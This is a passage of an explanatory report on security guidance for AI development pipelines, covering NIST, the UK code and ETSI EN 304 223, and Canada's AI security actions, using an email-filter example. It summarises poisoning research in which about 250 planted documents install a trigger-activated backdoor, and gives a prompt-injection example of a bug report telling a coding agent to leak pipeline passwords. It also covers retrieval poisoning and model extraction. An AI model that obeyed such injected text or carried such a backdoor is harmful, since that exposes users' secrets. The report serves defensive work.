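# Guidelines for building security into AI development pipelines: what exists and where checklists fall short

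## What does it mean to build security into an AI development pipeline?

An AI development pipeline is the series of steps, most of them automated, that turns data and code into a machine-learning model in use. An attacker can interfere at any step, by planting bad data, tampering with third-party software, or swapping or copying the finished model file. Building security in means placing checks throughout the pipeline, because a single review at the end comes too late to stop some of these attacks and cannot detect others. Governments, standards bodies and industry groups have published much guidance on how to do this, and most of its vocabulary comes from ordinary software engineering.

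### From DevOps to MLOps

Software companies used to separate the developers who wrote a program from the operations staff who installed and ran it. In DevOps, the same teams build, release and run the software, with most steps automated. One current description of DevOps is *DevSecOps Practices* (2026), a guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing with a group of technology companies. NIST (2026) released the first parts in March and took comments on a later version until 9 November.

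DevOps relies on the CI/CD pipeline, which stands for continuous integration and continuous delivery. In continuous integration, automated steps rebuild and test the program each time a developer commits a change (saves it to the team's shared store of code). Continuous delivery sends the version that passed to a place where servers or customers can fetch it. Some writers use CD to mean continuous *deployment*, where the pipeline also puts the new version into service, but the *Open Source Project Security Baseline* (2026), from an industry group called the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), excludes that meaning. Anything a pipeline takes in or produces, such as a dataset, a model file or a log, is an artefact.

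Early DevOps teams often left security to a review just before release, so a flaw introduced in the first week might not be found until the last, or might never be found. DevSecOps builds security checks into the pipeline instead. NIST divides the work into seven phases (plan, develop, build, test, release, deploy, operate) and adds gates that stop a change unless it meets a stated condition. Findings from the gates go back to the planners, who adjust the requirements.

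MLOps extends DevOps to machine learning. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MLOps Overview* (2025) defines it as a set of repeatable processes that cover the data, the software and the model. Suppose a company wants a model that filters scam emails. Data engineers collect old messages, strip out personal details and label each one as scam or legitimate. Data scientists rarely train a model from scratch, so they download a language model that someone else has trained and continue training it on the labelled emails, a step called fine-tuning. During training, software compares the model's guesses with the labels and adjusts the model weights, the numbers that determine what the model does, to make its next guesses slightly better.

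The pipeline then evaluates the model on emails not used in training, measuring how many scams it catches and how much honest mail it blocks by mistake. If the results are good enough, the pipeline packages the weights with the code that runs them, and engineers connect the package to the mail server. When scammers change their wording, the model becomes less accurate. Monitoring detects the drop and triggers retraining on newer mail, which starts the cycle again, sometimes without anyone deciding to do so.

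MLOps with security built into each stage is called MLSecOps, or SecMLOps by some authors. It involves people who may not have worked together before. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that data scientists often have little experience building production software. Yet they choose the datasets and the downloaded models, and those choices greatly affect security.

### How a model differs from a program

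A programmer can work out what an ordinary program will do by reading its source code, but a model's behaviour comes largely from its training data, so changing the data changes the product even when the code stays the same. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, describe this as a blurring of the boundary between code and data. It allows attacks with no real equivalent in ordinary software. OpenSSF's *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* includes the example of an insider who edits one configuration file so that a less reliable source supplies 70% of the training data instead of half. The model gets worse even though every item of data still passes its own check.

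The weights don't help a reviewer, because the file contains only numbers. Source code has a log of who changed which line and when, but weights have no such history. Final weights exist only once training is over, and Booth and colleagues concede that nobody can fully track all the collection, processing and training behind them. They advise applying secure practices as far as possible and documenting the parts of the model that those practices do not cover. This is sensible, but it means accepting gaps in the provenance, the record of where an artefact came from and how it was made.

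Rebuilding a model is also expensive. Engineers who distrust a compiled program can often build it again from clean source code and compare the results. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and anyone who wanted a clean copy would have to repeat that training. Many commercial language models are far larger.

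Finally, much of the material used to build an AI system comes from strangers. Most ordinary programs also rely on packages that volunteers wrote, but an engineer who is suspicious of a package can read it. A downloaded model is close to unreadable, and a dataset scraped from the web is too big for anyone to read through.

### The main threats

A software product's supply chain is the people, tools and components involved in making it. *Strategies for the Integration of Software Supply Chain Security* (Chandramouli, Kautz and Torres-Arias, 2024) divides an attack on this chain into three stages: the attacker compromises an artefact, a step or a person; the compromise travels down the chain; and the attacker exploits whoever is at the far end. Such attacks appeal to attackers because they get into well-guarded organisations through trusted channels, such as software updates, and can reach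 many victims at once.

Six threats come up again and again in the guidance:

- Data poisoning, or planting material in training data to change how the trained model behaves: an attacker slips forged messages into the email filter's training set so that it lets a certain kind of scam through.
- Malicious model files: a model on a public download site contains hidden code that runs on the data scientist's computer as soon as the file is open.
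- Compromised software dependencies, a dependency being any outside package that a program needs: an attacker publishes a package under almost the same name as one of the company's own, and the automated build fetches the wrong one.
- Theft of weights: an intruder copies an unencrypted model file from a poorly protected server.
- Stolen pipeline credentials: an attacker takes the build system's signing key and uses it to pass off malicious software as the company's own.
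- Prompt injection, or hiding instructions in text that a model will read: a bug report contains a line telling an AI coding agent to paste the pipeline's passwords into its reply.

Prompt injection, once mainly a problem for finished products, now also affects the development pipeline because, as NIST observes, AI agents have moved from recommending changes to carrying out multi-step development tasks on their own. The CD Foundation, an industry group for continuous delivery, therefore lists controlling agents' permissions as a task for the phase before any software is built.

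Data poisoning is the threat least suited to conventional checks, and experiments by Souly and colleagues show why. The team trained 72 models, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. A hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. This contradicts earlier researchers' assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make very large models impractical to poison.

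The team chose gibberish, a fairly mild harm, because it is easy to measure during training. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the hidden behaviour. But when they fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. Without the trigger the models behaved normally, so an evaluation gate that tests the email filter only on ordinary mail would probably let a poisoned version through. This is a strong reason to check incoming data as well.

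### Kinds of guidance

The published guidance comes in several forms. Principles are the least specific and give little more than an aim, such as "secure your supply chain". A checklist is a list of things that should be true or done, with little detail on how, when or by whom. OpenSSF's *OSPS Baseline checklist* (2026) is a clear example, with 64 requirements for open-source projects and an empty box beside each.

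OpenSSF also publishes the same requirements as a catalogue of controls, or individual safeguards. The catalogue adds the reason for each control, a recommendation for meeting it, and references to matching parts of other frameworks. It sorts the requirements into three levels so that a hobby project with two users does not face the same demands as a package that thousands rely on.

A standard consists of numbered requirements, called provisions, whose verbs have fixed meanings. In the convention NIST follows, "shall" marks a strict requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" something permitted. This fixed wording lets an assessor check the provisions one by one and decide whether an organisation conforms.

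Process-level guidance specifies who does each task, when and how they do it, what evidence they keep and what happens if a check fails. The guide by Chandramouli and colleagues comes close to this for ordinary software.

The forms overlap, and a document's label may not match its contents. Booth and colleagues say their table of practices "is not a checklist to follow" but a starting point for organisations to adapt to their own risks, yet a hurried reader could easily use it as a checklist. Checklists can also be useful as part of a process. Chandramouli and colleagues, for example, recommend tools that attach a checklist to each step of the pipeline and enforce it.

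### Five questions, and one item written twice

It is more useful, then, to look at individual requirements and ask the same five questions of each:

1. Who acts?
2. At what point in the pipeline?
3. By what method?
4. What evidence remains afterwards?
5. What happens on failure?

The answers show how much a requirement leaves the reader to work out, but not whether the check is any good, since even a fully specified test can be useless.

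Most security guidance includes some form of "scan dependencies". The usual method is software composition analysis. AWS's *Validate third-party components using software composition analysis* explains that a tool checks the list of a program's outside components for known vulnerabilities. A checklist item might read "Scan third-party dependencies for known vulnerabilities", which hints at the method but leaves out where and how often to scan and what to do with the results. A developer who ran a free scanner on one laptop months ago and never opened the results could tick the box in good faith.

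The OpenSSF version is much more specific. Its top level, for projects with many regular users, requires projects to automatically check every change against a written policy and block any that violates it, unless someone has declared the vulnerability non-exploitable. It is less clear who writes the policy and who may declare a vulnerability non-exploitable, although a separate requirement has projects describe their members' roles. The wording also doesn't require anyone to keep the scan results.

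Written out as a process, drawing mostly on Chandramouli and colleagues and NIST, the same item might read:

> The security team keeps a list of trusted sources and decides how severe a vulnerability must be to block a change. A developer who adds or updates a package verifies its signature and scans it before committing the change. The pipeline repeats the scan on every proposed change, including the package's own dependencies. A part of the build system that developers do not control signs and dates the result and puts it in tamper-proof storage. If the scan finds a vulnerability that is too severe, the pipeline blocks the change and notifies the developer. Only a named member of the security team can grant an exception, in writing and with an expiry date. The pipeline rescans stored packages every night and deploys only those with a clean scan from the past seven days.

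The nightly scan, the seven-day limit and the rule on exceptions are illustrations, and another organisation might reasonably choose differently. A time limit is useful because scanners' databases keep growing, so a package that looked clean in March may have a known flaw by June. Chandramouli and colleagues say that recent scans give better assurance, but they leave the cut-off to each organisation. Developers are not allowed to do the signing because an attacker who had taken over a developer's account could then forge a clean result.

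Scanners raise false alarms, and Chandramouli and colleagues warn that developers stop paying attention when there are too many. They also accept that introducing all their measures at once would greatly disrupt any company. For these reasons, a small team might reasonably prefer the one-line version, as long as someone on the team knows what it leaves out.

The scan would not flag 250 forged emails in the email filter's training set. It covers the software around the model, because databases of known vulnerabilities exist for that software. The NIST guide does not address this problem either, because NIST puts MLOps outside the project's scope, along with AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of the models, datasets and software in an AI system.

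## What do the UK's guidelines require, and how did they become a European standard?

Unlike the NIST project, the UK's guidance covers models and training data as well as ordinary software. It began as advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency. In December 2025 it became a European Standard, EN 304 223, with 72 numbered provisions. Most of the substance was in place by 2023. The later versions made it clearer who has to do what, but dropped some useful technical detail.

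### From advice to numbered provisions

The series starts with the NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning*, written for people who develop, deploy or operate a system with a machine-learning component. Its headings include analysing a model's inherent vulnerabilities, securing the supply chain, and managing models and datasets over their full life cycle. Another heading, "Raise awareness of ML threats and risks", became the first principle of the European Standard almost unchanged.

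The NCSC published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* jointly with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in November 2023. Twenty-three agencies from 18 countries, including Canada, Germany, Japan, Nigeria and Singapore, endorsed the Guidelines. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the contributors. The Guidelines also introduced a four-stage structure: secure design, secure development, secure deployment, and secure operation and maintenance. The agencies kept these stages close to existing practice for ordinary software, including NIST's Secure Software Development Framework.

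The agencies also want providers of AI components to take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain, and to warn them of any risk the provider cannot remove. Those users usually can't see enough of a component to judge the risks themselves.

Each item in the Guidelines describes a well-run organisation in the present tense, for example "You know where your assets reside". The Guidelines lack the numbered requirements and the verbs with fixed meanings that a standard would have. They give a clear picture of good practice, but an assessor would struggle to decide whether a particular company had achieved it.

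The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published on 31 January 2025, turned the advice into numbered provisions that use "shall" and "should". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had consulted on the plan from May to August 2024. It reports that 80% of respondents endorsed the plan and that support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%, though people who respond to a consultation on AI security are probably more interested in the subject than most.

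The code added an end-of-life phase, which covers disposing of the model and its data. It also replaced the Guidelines' division between providers and users with five roles. The NCSC had already conceded that this division was becoming uncommon, because many providers build other companies' models and data into their own products. DSIT describes the code as an addendum to its code for ordinary software, so a company that reads only the AI code will miss some of the basics.

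From the start, DSIT planned to submit the code to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. ETSI is one of three bodies that the EU recognises as European standards organisations, and it has more than 900 members, including companies, universities and governments (ETSI, 2026). In April 2025, ETSI published the text as a technical specification, TS 104 223.

Upgrading this to a European Standard required a wider review. The national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries commented, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026). The resulting standard, EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), was adopted on 8 December 2025. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

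The review left the provisions nearly word for word as they were in the UK code. The definition of end-users still refers to what "the voluntary Code" expects, a phrase left over from the British original. ETSI added notes on how the roles relate to the EU's AI Act and matched the phases to an international standard on AI terms. The main gain was status, since a buyer anywhere in Europe can now cite a single recognised text in a contract.

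More changed between the Guidelines and the code of practice. In 2023 the agencies told organisations to treat a downloaded model as untrusted code, scan it and isolate it, but no provision of EN 304 223 says to do this. The standard also omits the advice to make the most secure settings the default. An engineer worried about malicious model files will therefore learn more from the Guidelines, which ETSI still lists among its references.

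### Roles and duties

The standard assigns duties to organisations by role. Developers create or adapt a model or system, and System Operators deploy it in their own infrastructure or maintain it. Data Custodians control who may use the data and maintain its integrity. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system. One organisation can have several roles. The company with the email filter would have the first three, because fine-tuning a downloaded model counts as adapting it.

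The fifth group, Affected Entities, covers people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems, which is probably a mistake for "indirectly affected". The UK code has the same wording, so if it is a mistake, no one corrected it during the European procedure.

Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain a "shall" and 23 contain only a "should". They fall under 13 principles in five phases:

| Phase | Principle | "Shall" | "Should" only |
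|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats and risks | 4 | 1 |
| Secure design | 2. Design for security as well as functionality and performance | 8 | 1 |
| Secure design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 5 | 2 |
| Secure design | 4. Enable human responsibility | 1 | 4 |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 6 | 1 |
| Secure development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 5 | 1 |
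| Secure development | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 0 |
| Secure development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 3 | 3 |
| Secure development | 9. Test and evaluate | 2 | 4 |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain updates, patches and mitigations | 2 | 2 |
| Secure maintenance | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 1 | 3 |
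| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 | 0 |

Four of the 49 provisions also include a "should". For example, a company that works with an external provider must carry out due diligence but is only advised to make sure the provider follows the standard.

Strict duties are rarest under the principles on human responsibility, monitoring and testing, while every supply-chain provision is a duty. For example, operators must log what the system and its users do, but analysing those logs is only recommended, so an operator could conform without anyone reading them.

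The count is only a rough guide, because the provisions differ so much in what they demand. One requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems are designed and built to withstand adversarial attacks, meaning inputs crafted to make a model fail. Nobody can yet guarantee that for a large language model, and under the next principle ETSI accepts that AI systems will keep a higher level of risk whatever controls are in place. A provision on telling users about an update, which takes one email, counts equally in the table.

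### Models and data from outside

Respondents to the 2024 consultation wanted to know how to put the code into practice. The UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) explains that DSIT commissioned an implementation guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect who co-leads work on a widely used list of the top ten risks for language-model applications. Officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each draft. The guide went to ETSI along with the code, and ETSI published it in May 2025 as TR 104 128, *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

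For each provision, the guide describes the threat and suggests measures. It then applies the measures to four scenarios: a chatbot built on another company's language model, a fraud detector that a mid-size software company makes by further training an openly available model, a large provider of language models, and a small organisation that releases its model openly. The fraud detector and the email filter have almost the same pipeline, so the examples for one mostly suit the other.

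That pipeline starts with a downloaded model and some software packages. Provision 5.2.3-1 says only that developers and operators "shall follow secure software supply chain processes for their AI model and system development". It names no particular process. The guide suggests several for the fraud detector:

- The company keeps a bill of materials for its software (an SBOM) and makes its own equivalent for the model. A script checks the model's list against the company's approved standards.
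- It scans outside components regularly, for example every day. It patches critical vulnerabilities within 48 hours, moderate ones within 14 days and low-risk ones within 30 days.
- It also scans downloaded models for hidden code.

The last of these restores part of the 2023 Guidelines' advice on untrusted models, but only as an example in an optional guide. A company that ignores it can still claim to follow a secure process of its own choosing. ETSI also acknowledges that SBOMs do not cover models or datasets and that equivalents for AI were still emerging in May 2025. Until they mature, it advises companies to rely on their MLOps tools and on checksums, short values that reveal whether a file has changed.

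The standard lets an operator use a model that has no documentation if it is the best one available, provided the operator justifies the choice in writing, assesses the risk, puts safeguards in place and shares the justification with users.

In the guide's example of such a case, the fraud-detection company finds a model on a public site that raises fewer false alarms than any other, but its developer can't say much about how it was made. The company records how the model compares with other models, scans the file and tests how well the model resists manipulated inputs. It also hires former members of the model's development team to help with testing, and at first uses the model only on low-risk cases.

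This seems a lenient way to treat an undocumented model, because none of these steps would reliably find a hidden trigger like the ones Souly and colleagues planted. The written justification at least records who accepted the risk and why.

A model's published test scores come from whoever released it. Provision 5.2.3-3 tells developers and operators to "re-run evaluations on released models that they intend on using". For the email filter, this would mean testing the downloaded model again before building on it. The provision doesn't specify which evaluations to run or what result is good enough.

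The guide recommends a reusable set of tests that the company can repeat when circumstances change. In its example, a new money-laundering law makes some previously normal payments suspicious, and the company uses its tests to check whether the detector is out of date. The chatbot company, however, may consult other people's evaluations instead. That is realistic for a small company using a very large model, but it is hard to reconcile with the recommendation to "re-run" tests.

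ETSI warns that developers will probably discover poisoned public data only after training, if at all. It therefore requires them to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they used it. Provision 5.2.4-2.1 recommends recording at least the source, such as the address of each web page, and the date and time of collection.

Suppose the owner of a web forum announces that intruders planted false posts there between 3 and 9 June. A developer who recorded the address and collection time of each page can check whether any training data came from the forum that week. A developer who wrote down only "public forums, 2026" can't, but might still conform, because the detailed record is only recommended (a "should"). Making it a requirement (a "shall") would have added little work, since the software that collects the pages already handles the address and can easily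 add the time. The guide is stricter for community projects, where contributors have to fill in both before the project accepts their data.

Good records help only after somebody has reported the poisoning. They are also less useful for the email filter, whose training data is mostly private mail. A separate duty does cover the filter. It requires developers, operators and data custodians to apply "checks and sanitisation" to data, and to repeat them when they revise the model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. For the fraud detector, the guide advises removing incorrect or malicious entries, which more or less restates the goal. Forged emails that look like ordinary mail would be hard to pick out, and the data engineers most need a method for finding them.

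### Building, releasing and updating

Provision 5.2.2-3 covers training and requires separate environments for development and for tuning models. Technical controls must keep them separate and give each person only the access their work requires. Training data that isn't public must stay in the training and development environments, so an attacker who breaks into the server that filters live mail should not find the private messages used for training.

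Under the guide, the fraud-detection company would develop with anonymised or artificial transactions where possible. It would track each version of its models in a registry, and an automated pipeline would act as a gate, moving a model into use only after testing and approval, so nobody could copy one straight from a laptop to the live server. The provision itself mentions neither the registry nor the approval, and a company could satisfy it by keeping two environments well separated, even if it moved files between them carelessly.

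Provision 5.2.5-1 requires developers to ensure that every model, application or system has been tested as part of a security assessment before they release it to operators or end-users. Operators must test again before deployment, with the developers' help. Using independent testers and sharing the results with operators are recommended but not required.

ETSI advises basing the tests on threats the company has already identified. The fraud detector's most likely attackers are criminals who disguise their transactions, so its testers try to get transactions like these past the model. They also test the ordinary software around it. Scammers disguise their wording in much the same way, so this approach would work well for the email filter too.

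Read literally, though, the provision doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model after testing reveals a serious flaw. Other provisions limit the harm by requiring developers to manage security risks and tell operators about threats they cannot resolve. The guide goes further by recommending that the pipeline run the tests so that the company finds and fixes problems before release, which is more useful to a pipeline engineer than the provision itself.

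Provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires developers to release cryptographic hashes for model components they share with others. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so a customer can check a downloaded file by calculating its hash and comparing it with the published one. The guide suggests that open developers publish hashes in several places, including the download site, their own website and their code repository. This is sensible because an attacker who can replace a file on one site can probably replace the hash beside it.

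The 2023 Guidelines were stricter on this point, recommending hashes or digital signatures of both models and datasets as soon as training ends. With an early hash, a company can check within its own pipeline that the weights it deploys are the ones training produced. The standard's provision applies only to components that go to other parties, and it drops signatures, which would also show who released the file. No provision explicitly calls for recipients to check a hash, although a general duty to have tools for authenticating AI assets comes close. Checking a hash also wouldn't reveal that a model was poisoned before the hash was calculated, because a hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since then.

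Under Provision 5.4.1-2, developers should treat a major update to a released model as a new version and repeat the security testing and evaluation. The reasoning goes back to the Guidelines, where the agencies pointed out that changes to data, models or prompts can change how a system behaves.

ETSI does not define "major". The email filter may retrain itself on new mail every week, and the model could be quite different after a year even if no single week's change looks large. In the guide, the fraud-detection company tests again after "major retraining" with new datasets, which leaves the question open. One could argue that each retrained model is a new release and therefore needs a security test under the stricter provision 5.2.5-1. A cautious company would read it that way and automate the tests, since running them by hand every week would be tedious.

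If a bad update gets through, operators should be able to restore a "known good state". In one of the guide's examples, a 20% jump in fraud signals triggers an investigation. The team isolates the recent training data, finds skewed entries and returns to an earlier version of the model. This works only if the company has kept that earlier version and knows which data went into it, so the provisions on inventories and records are very important here.

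### Checking and certification

Neither the standard nor the guide explains how to prove that an organisation conforms. ETSI puts the question outside the guide's scope. The guide also leaves some figures blank, for instance suggesting a limit of "X requests per minute". "Regularly" can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk. This flexibility makes sense in a guide meant for hospitals, law firms and large software companies, but two competent assessors could look at the same pipeline and disagree about whether it conforms.

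A third document, TS 104 216, is supposed to settle such matters. The standard already refers readers to it for guidance on evaluating AI systems against the provisions. In January 2026, however, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, from the British technology trade association techUK, described it as still in development. As of mid-2026, there is no public sign of a finished version, or of anyone issuing certificates against EN 304 223. Until that changes, a supplier's claim to meet the standard rests on its own assertion or on an assessor's private method, and a buyer should ask to see the evidence for each provision.

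Also in January 2026, ETSI (2026) released a similar-sounding document, TS 104 008, which sets out a method for continuously checking AI systems that keep changing. This general method for monitoring compliance covers quality, safety and transparency as well as security, so it does not replace a set of tests for the 72 provisions.

ETSI is also extending the series. It has announced a report that applies the standard's principles to generative AI, and in May 2026 it published TS 104 033, *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform*.

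### Legal status

The UK code is voluntary, so ignoring it is not itself illegal. The UK government defines "shall" as a requirement "for the voluntary Code", which means a company that claims to follow the code must meet every "shall" provision. The government promised to update the code and its guide to mirror ETSI's versions, but the official page still listed no update in May 2026. The differences between the UK and ETSI versions are too small to matter much in practice, though a company starting now might as well use the European text.

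Neither text is designed for academics who build and test AI systems only for research and will never deploy them. The wording mentions academics but not companies, so it is unclear whether a company's experimental model is covered. Ordinary in-house use is clearer, because the UK code counts an organisation that builds a system for its own staff as a developer.

The code probably also excludes businesses that offer or sell models without developing or deploying them. That could leave out sites that only host other people's model files, although many pipelines begin with a download from one.

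A European Standard can acquire some legal force in the EU, though it is not itself a law. If the European Commission requests a standard to support a law and then lists it in the EU's *Official Journal*, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Such a standard is called a harmonised standard. This matters for AI because Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that help to decide who gets a job, to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including protection against data poisoning where relevant.

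EN 304 223 does not appear to be a harmonised standard. ETSI cites the AI Act only as background reading, and the Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under related directives and regulations. A joint committee of two other European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards that will support the Act. The *Conformity assessment guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, described the harmonised standards as still pending, but it was written before the EU amended the Act in 2026.

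ETSI nevertheless promotes the standard as aligned with the AI Act and "positioned to support" its cybersecurity provisions. That description is partly justified, since the two address many of the same issues and ETSI has published a comparison of them. But a company that meets all 72 provisions would still have to show separately that a high-risk system complies with the Act.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, July 2026). A company could reasonably use EN 304 223 to prepare in the meantime, provided it leaves room to adjust once the harmonised standards arrive. The email filter is unlikely to count as high-risk, so EN 304 223 will probably remain voluntary for its makers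 unless their customers demand it.

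## What does Canada ask of organisations that build AI?

Canada asks for many of the same safeguards as the European Standard, but its guidance is much shorter and looser, and is advisory for private companies. The main document is the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Top 10 artificial intelligence security actions*. For secure development, the Centre refers readers to a long catalogue of controls for computer systems in general. It has also signed joint papers with agencies in other countries, including one on AI supply chains.

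### Ten actions for every kind of organisation

The Centre is part of the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency. It aims the list at organisations of all sizes and sectors, and some of the explanations suit that audience. For example, it explains prompt injection by describing a hacker who slips "sneaky commands" into a chat. The measures are terser, and a shop owner who reads "Apply output filtering and policy gating" would probably have to look up both terms.

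The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's AI actions are meant to support its *Top 10 IT security actions to protect internet-connected networks and information* (2021), "rather than replace them". A company that follows only the AI list could sign its models and still leave its servers badly protected. In a June statement on frontier AI, the Centre (2026) recommended using the two lists together.

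The ten actions fall under three pillars. Each action has its own bullet points, and counting every bullet as one measure gives a total of 76:

| Pillar | Action | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Protecting against adversarial use of AI | 1. Prompt injection and jailbreaks (talking a model out of its rules) | 9 |
| 1. Protecting against adversarial use of AI | 2. Deepfakes and impersonation | 10 |
| 1. Protecting against adversarial use of AI | 3. AI-powered attacks and fraud | 9 |
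| 2. Protecting AI systems | 4. Testing and red teaming | 8 |
| 2. Protecting AI systems | 5. Data poisoning | 6 |
| 2. Protecting AI systems | 6. Data usage and model theft | 5 |
| 2. Protecting AI systems | 7. Engineering and supply chain | 8 |
| 3. Protecting users and business processes | 8. Privacy, vendors and contracts | 10 |
| 3. Protecting users and business processes | 9. Human oversight | 3 |
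| 3. Protecting users and business processes | 10. Drift, errors, bias and overreliance | 8 |

Pillar 2 contains 27 of the 76 measures. Much of the rest is for people who use AI, or who face criminals using it. The Centre advises staff to confirm unusual requests through a second channel, citing a British engineering firm that lost millions in early 2024 after a deepfake video call. It also recommends contracts that stop vendors from training on a customer's data without permission, and controls on "shadow AI", the AI tools that employees use without approval.

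Pillar 1 is relevant to pipeline engineers as well as Pillar 2. It covers prompt injection, even though the target is often the company's own AI system. The advice there to restrict agents' tools and check files and code before running them applies directly to AI coding agents. Action 3 includes automated testing and code review. Action 10 calls for human review to catch "made-up components" in software. Coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish a malicious package under the invented name.

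### The four actions for developers

Action 5, on data poisoning, has the most useful advice for the email filter. The Centre tells organisations to track where data came from, keep each version of a dataset, look for anomalies in incoming data and harden the training environment. It also recommends an approval step before training or fine-tuning, and a plan for going back to earlier data and an earlier model. This approval step comes sooner than the one in ETSI's fraud-detection example, where the company tests and approves a model before putting it into use. Early approval can save an organisation from paying to train on data that a reviewer would have rejected.

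The Centre doesn't specify who should approve a training run or what that person should look at. An approver who sees only that 40,000 new emails have arrived from the usual source would have no reason to suspect that 250 of them are forged, and anomaly detection might miss them too. Keeping old versions of the dataset is probably more dependable, because the team can retrain from the last clean version once someone discovers the forgeries.

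Under Action 4, organisations should regularly test their models, pipelines and interfaces against known attacks, including poisoning, prompt injection and evasion (altering an input so that the model misjudges it). The Centre sets no frequency or pass mark. The action's title refers to testing "to identify modifications", but none of its measures explains how to tell whether someone has altered a model. Several cover recovery from incidents instead. Action 4 also contains the only numerical target in the ten actions, which is that operators of critical infrastructure should plan to keep running in isolation for up to three months.

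The example under Action 4 involves poisoning without access to training data. In July 2025, researchers found that planted documents could manipulate the answers of Microsoft 365 Copilot and similar systems. These systems use retrieval-augmented generation: they search a store of documents and pass the relevant ones to the model along with the user's question. A planted document can keep distorting answers without changing the model's weights, so testing the model alone before release would not reveal the problem. Tests have to include the document store and continue after release.

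Most of Action 6's advice on model theft concerns model extraction, in which an attacker sends the model many queries and trains a copy on its answers, without accessing the original file. The Centre recommends monitoring for mass queries, limiting their rate and requiring users to authenticate. Scammers could try something similar on the email filter by opening an account, sending themselves thousands of test messages, noting which ones arrive and using the results to train a copy that only needs to be good enough to practise on.

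The Centre pays less attention to intruders who copy the weights from a server. It recommends logging all access to models, which would record the theft but not prevent it. Access control and encryption would offer more protection, but they appear under Actions 5 and 8, which mainly concern data.

For engineering and the supply chain, the Centre asks organisations in Action 7 to keep an AI bill of materials, update their applications, and control and review changes. They should also sign models, code and other artefacts, or check hashes "as a start". Signing goes further than the European Standard, which requires developers to publish hashes but not signatures. The Centre asks for the bill of materials in two bullets, under different names, but doesn't specify a format in either. It gives the NullBulge group's 2024 attacks on AI tools as an example.

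Action 7 mentions dependency scanning in two words and doesn't describe the process, which would take a paragraph. Readers who want to know more have to turn to the catalogue.

### The catalogue behind Action 7

Action 7 tells organisations to have a sound general security programme before they add AI, and to align with "secure development frameworks (such as ITSP.10.033)". ITSP.10.033 is the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security and privacy controls and assurance activities catalogue* (2026), which took effect on 31 March 2026 and replaced an earlier Canadian catalogue. The Centre adapted it from NIST's general catalogue of controls, SP 800-53.

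The catalogue is 420 pages long and belongs to the Centre's *Cyber security and privacy risk management series* (2026). It is only loosely a secure development framework, since just one of its 20 families of controls is mainly about acquiring and developing systems. Others cover subjects such as physical security and staff screening.

The Centre compares the catalogue to a toolbox and puts the process in two companion documents. ITSP.10.036 deals with whole organisations and ITSP.10.037 with individual systems. The lifecycle approach itself goes back to Communications Security Establishment Canada's *IT security risk management* (2012), which set out these steps for a government system:

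1. At the start of a project, the team brings in the people responsible for security and chooses controls that suit the sensitivity of the work.
2. During development, it builds the controls into the design, assesses the threats and tests the security features.
3. It then installs and tests the complete system, which needs formal authority to operate before it goes into service.
4. Operations staff monitor the system. If the risk becomes unacceptable, the officials who authorised it can withdraw that authority.
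5. When the system is no longer needed, operations staff dispose of its sensitive parts securely.

This process assigns roles and requires approval before release. But the authority covers a whole information system, which doesn't suit an email filter that retrains itself every week. As with ETSI's undefined "major" update, the company would need its own rule for when a changed model needs new approval.

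The new series adds privacy and extends the approach from federal departments to critical infrastructure. The catalogue separates controls, which protect a system, from assurance activities, which give people reason to trust that the controls work. Most of the entries on development are assurance activities, so they focus more on evidence than the Top 10 list does.

Many of the entries have blanks for the organisation to fill in. Under RA-05, the Centre's entry on vulnerability scanning, an organisation scans its systems at a frequency it chooses, and again when someone reports a new vulnerability that could affect those systems. It analyses the results, fixes genuine flaws within a time limit it sets, and shares what it learned with people it names. The entry covers most of what "dependency scanning" leaves out.

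Each organisation fills in the blanks in the controls, so a small charity and a tax agency can use the same text. An assessor can then check whether a company that wrote "within 14 days" meets that limit, though a careless company could set a lax one, such as "within a year". Filling in the blanks is also not enough, since the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that "Simply restating controls does not constitute an organizational policy or procedure."

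Three of the entries are especially relevant to a development pipeline:

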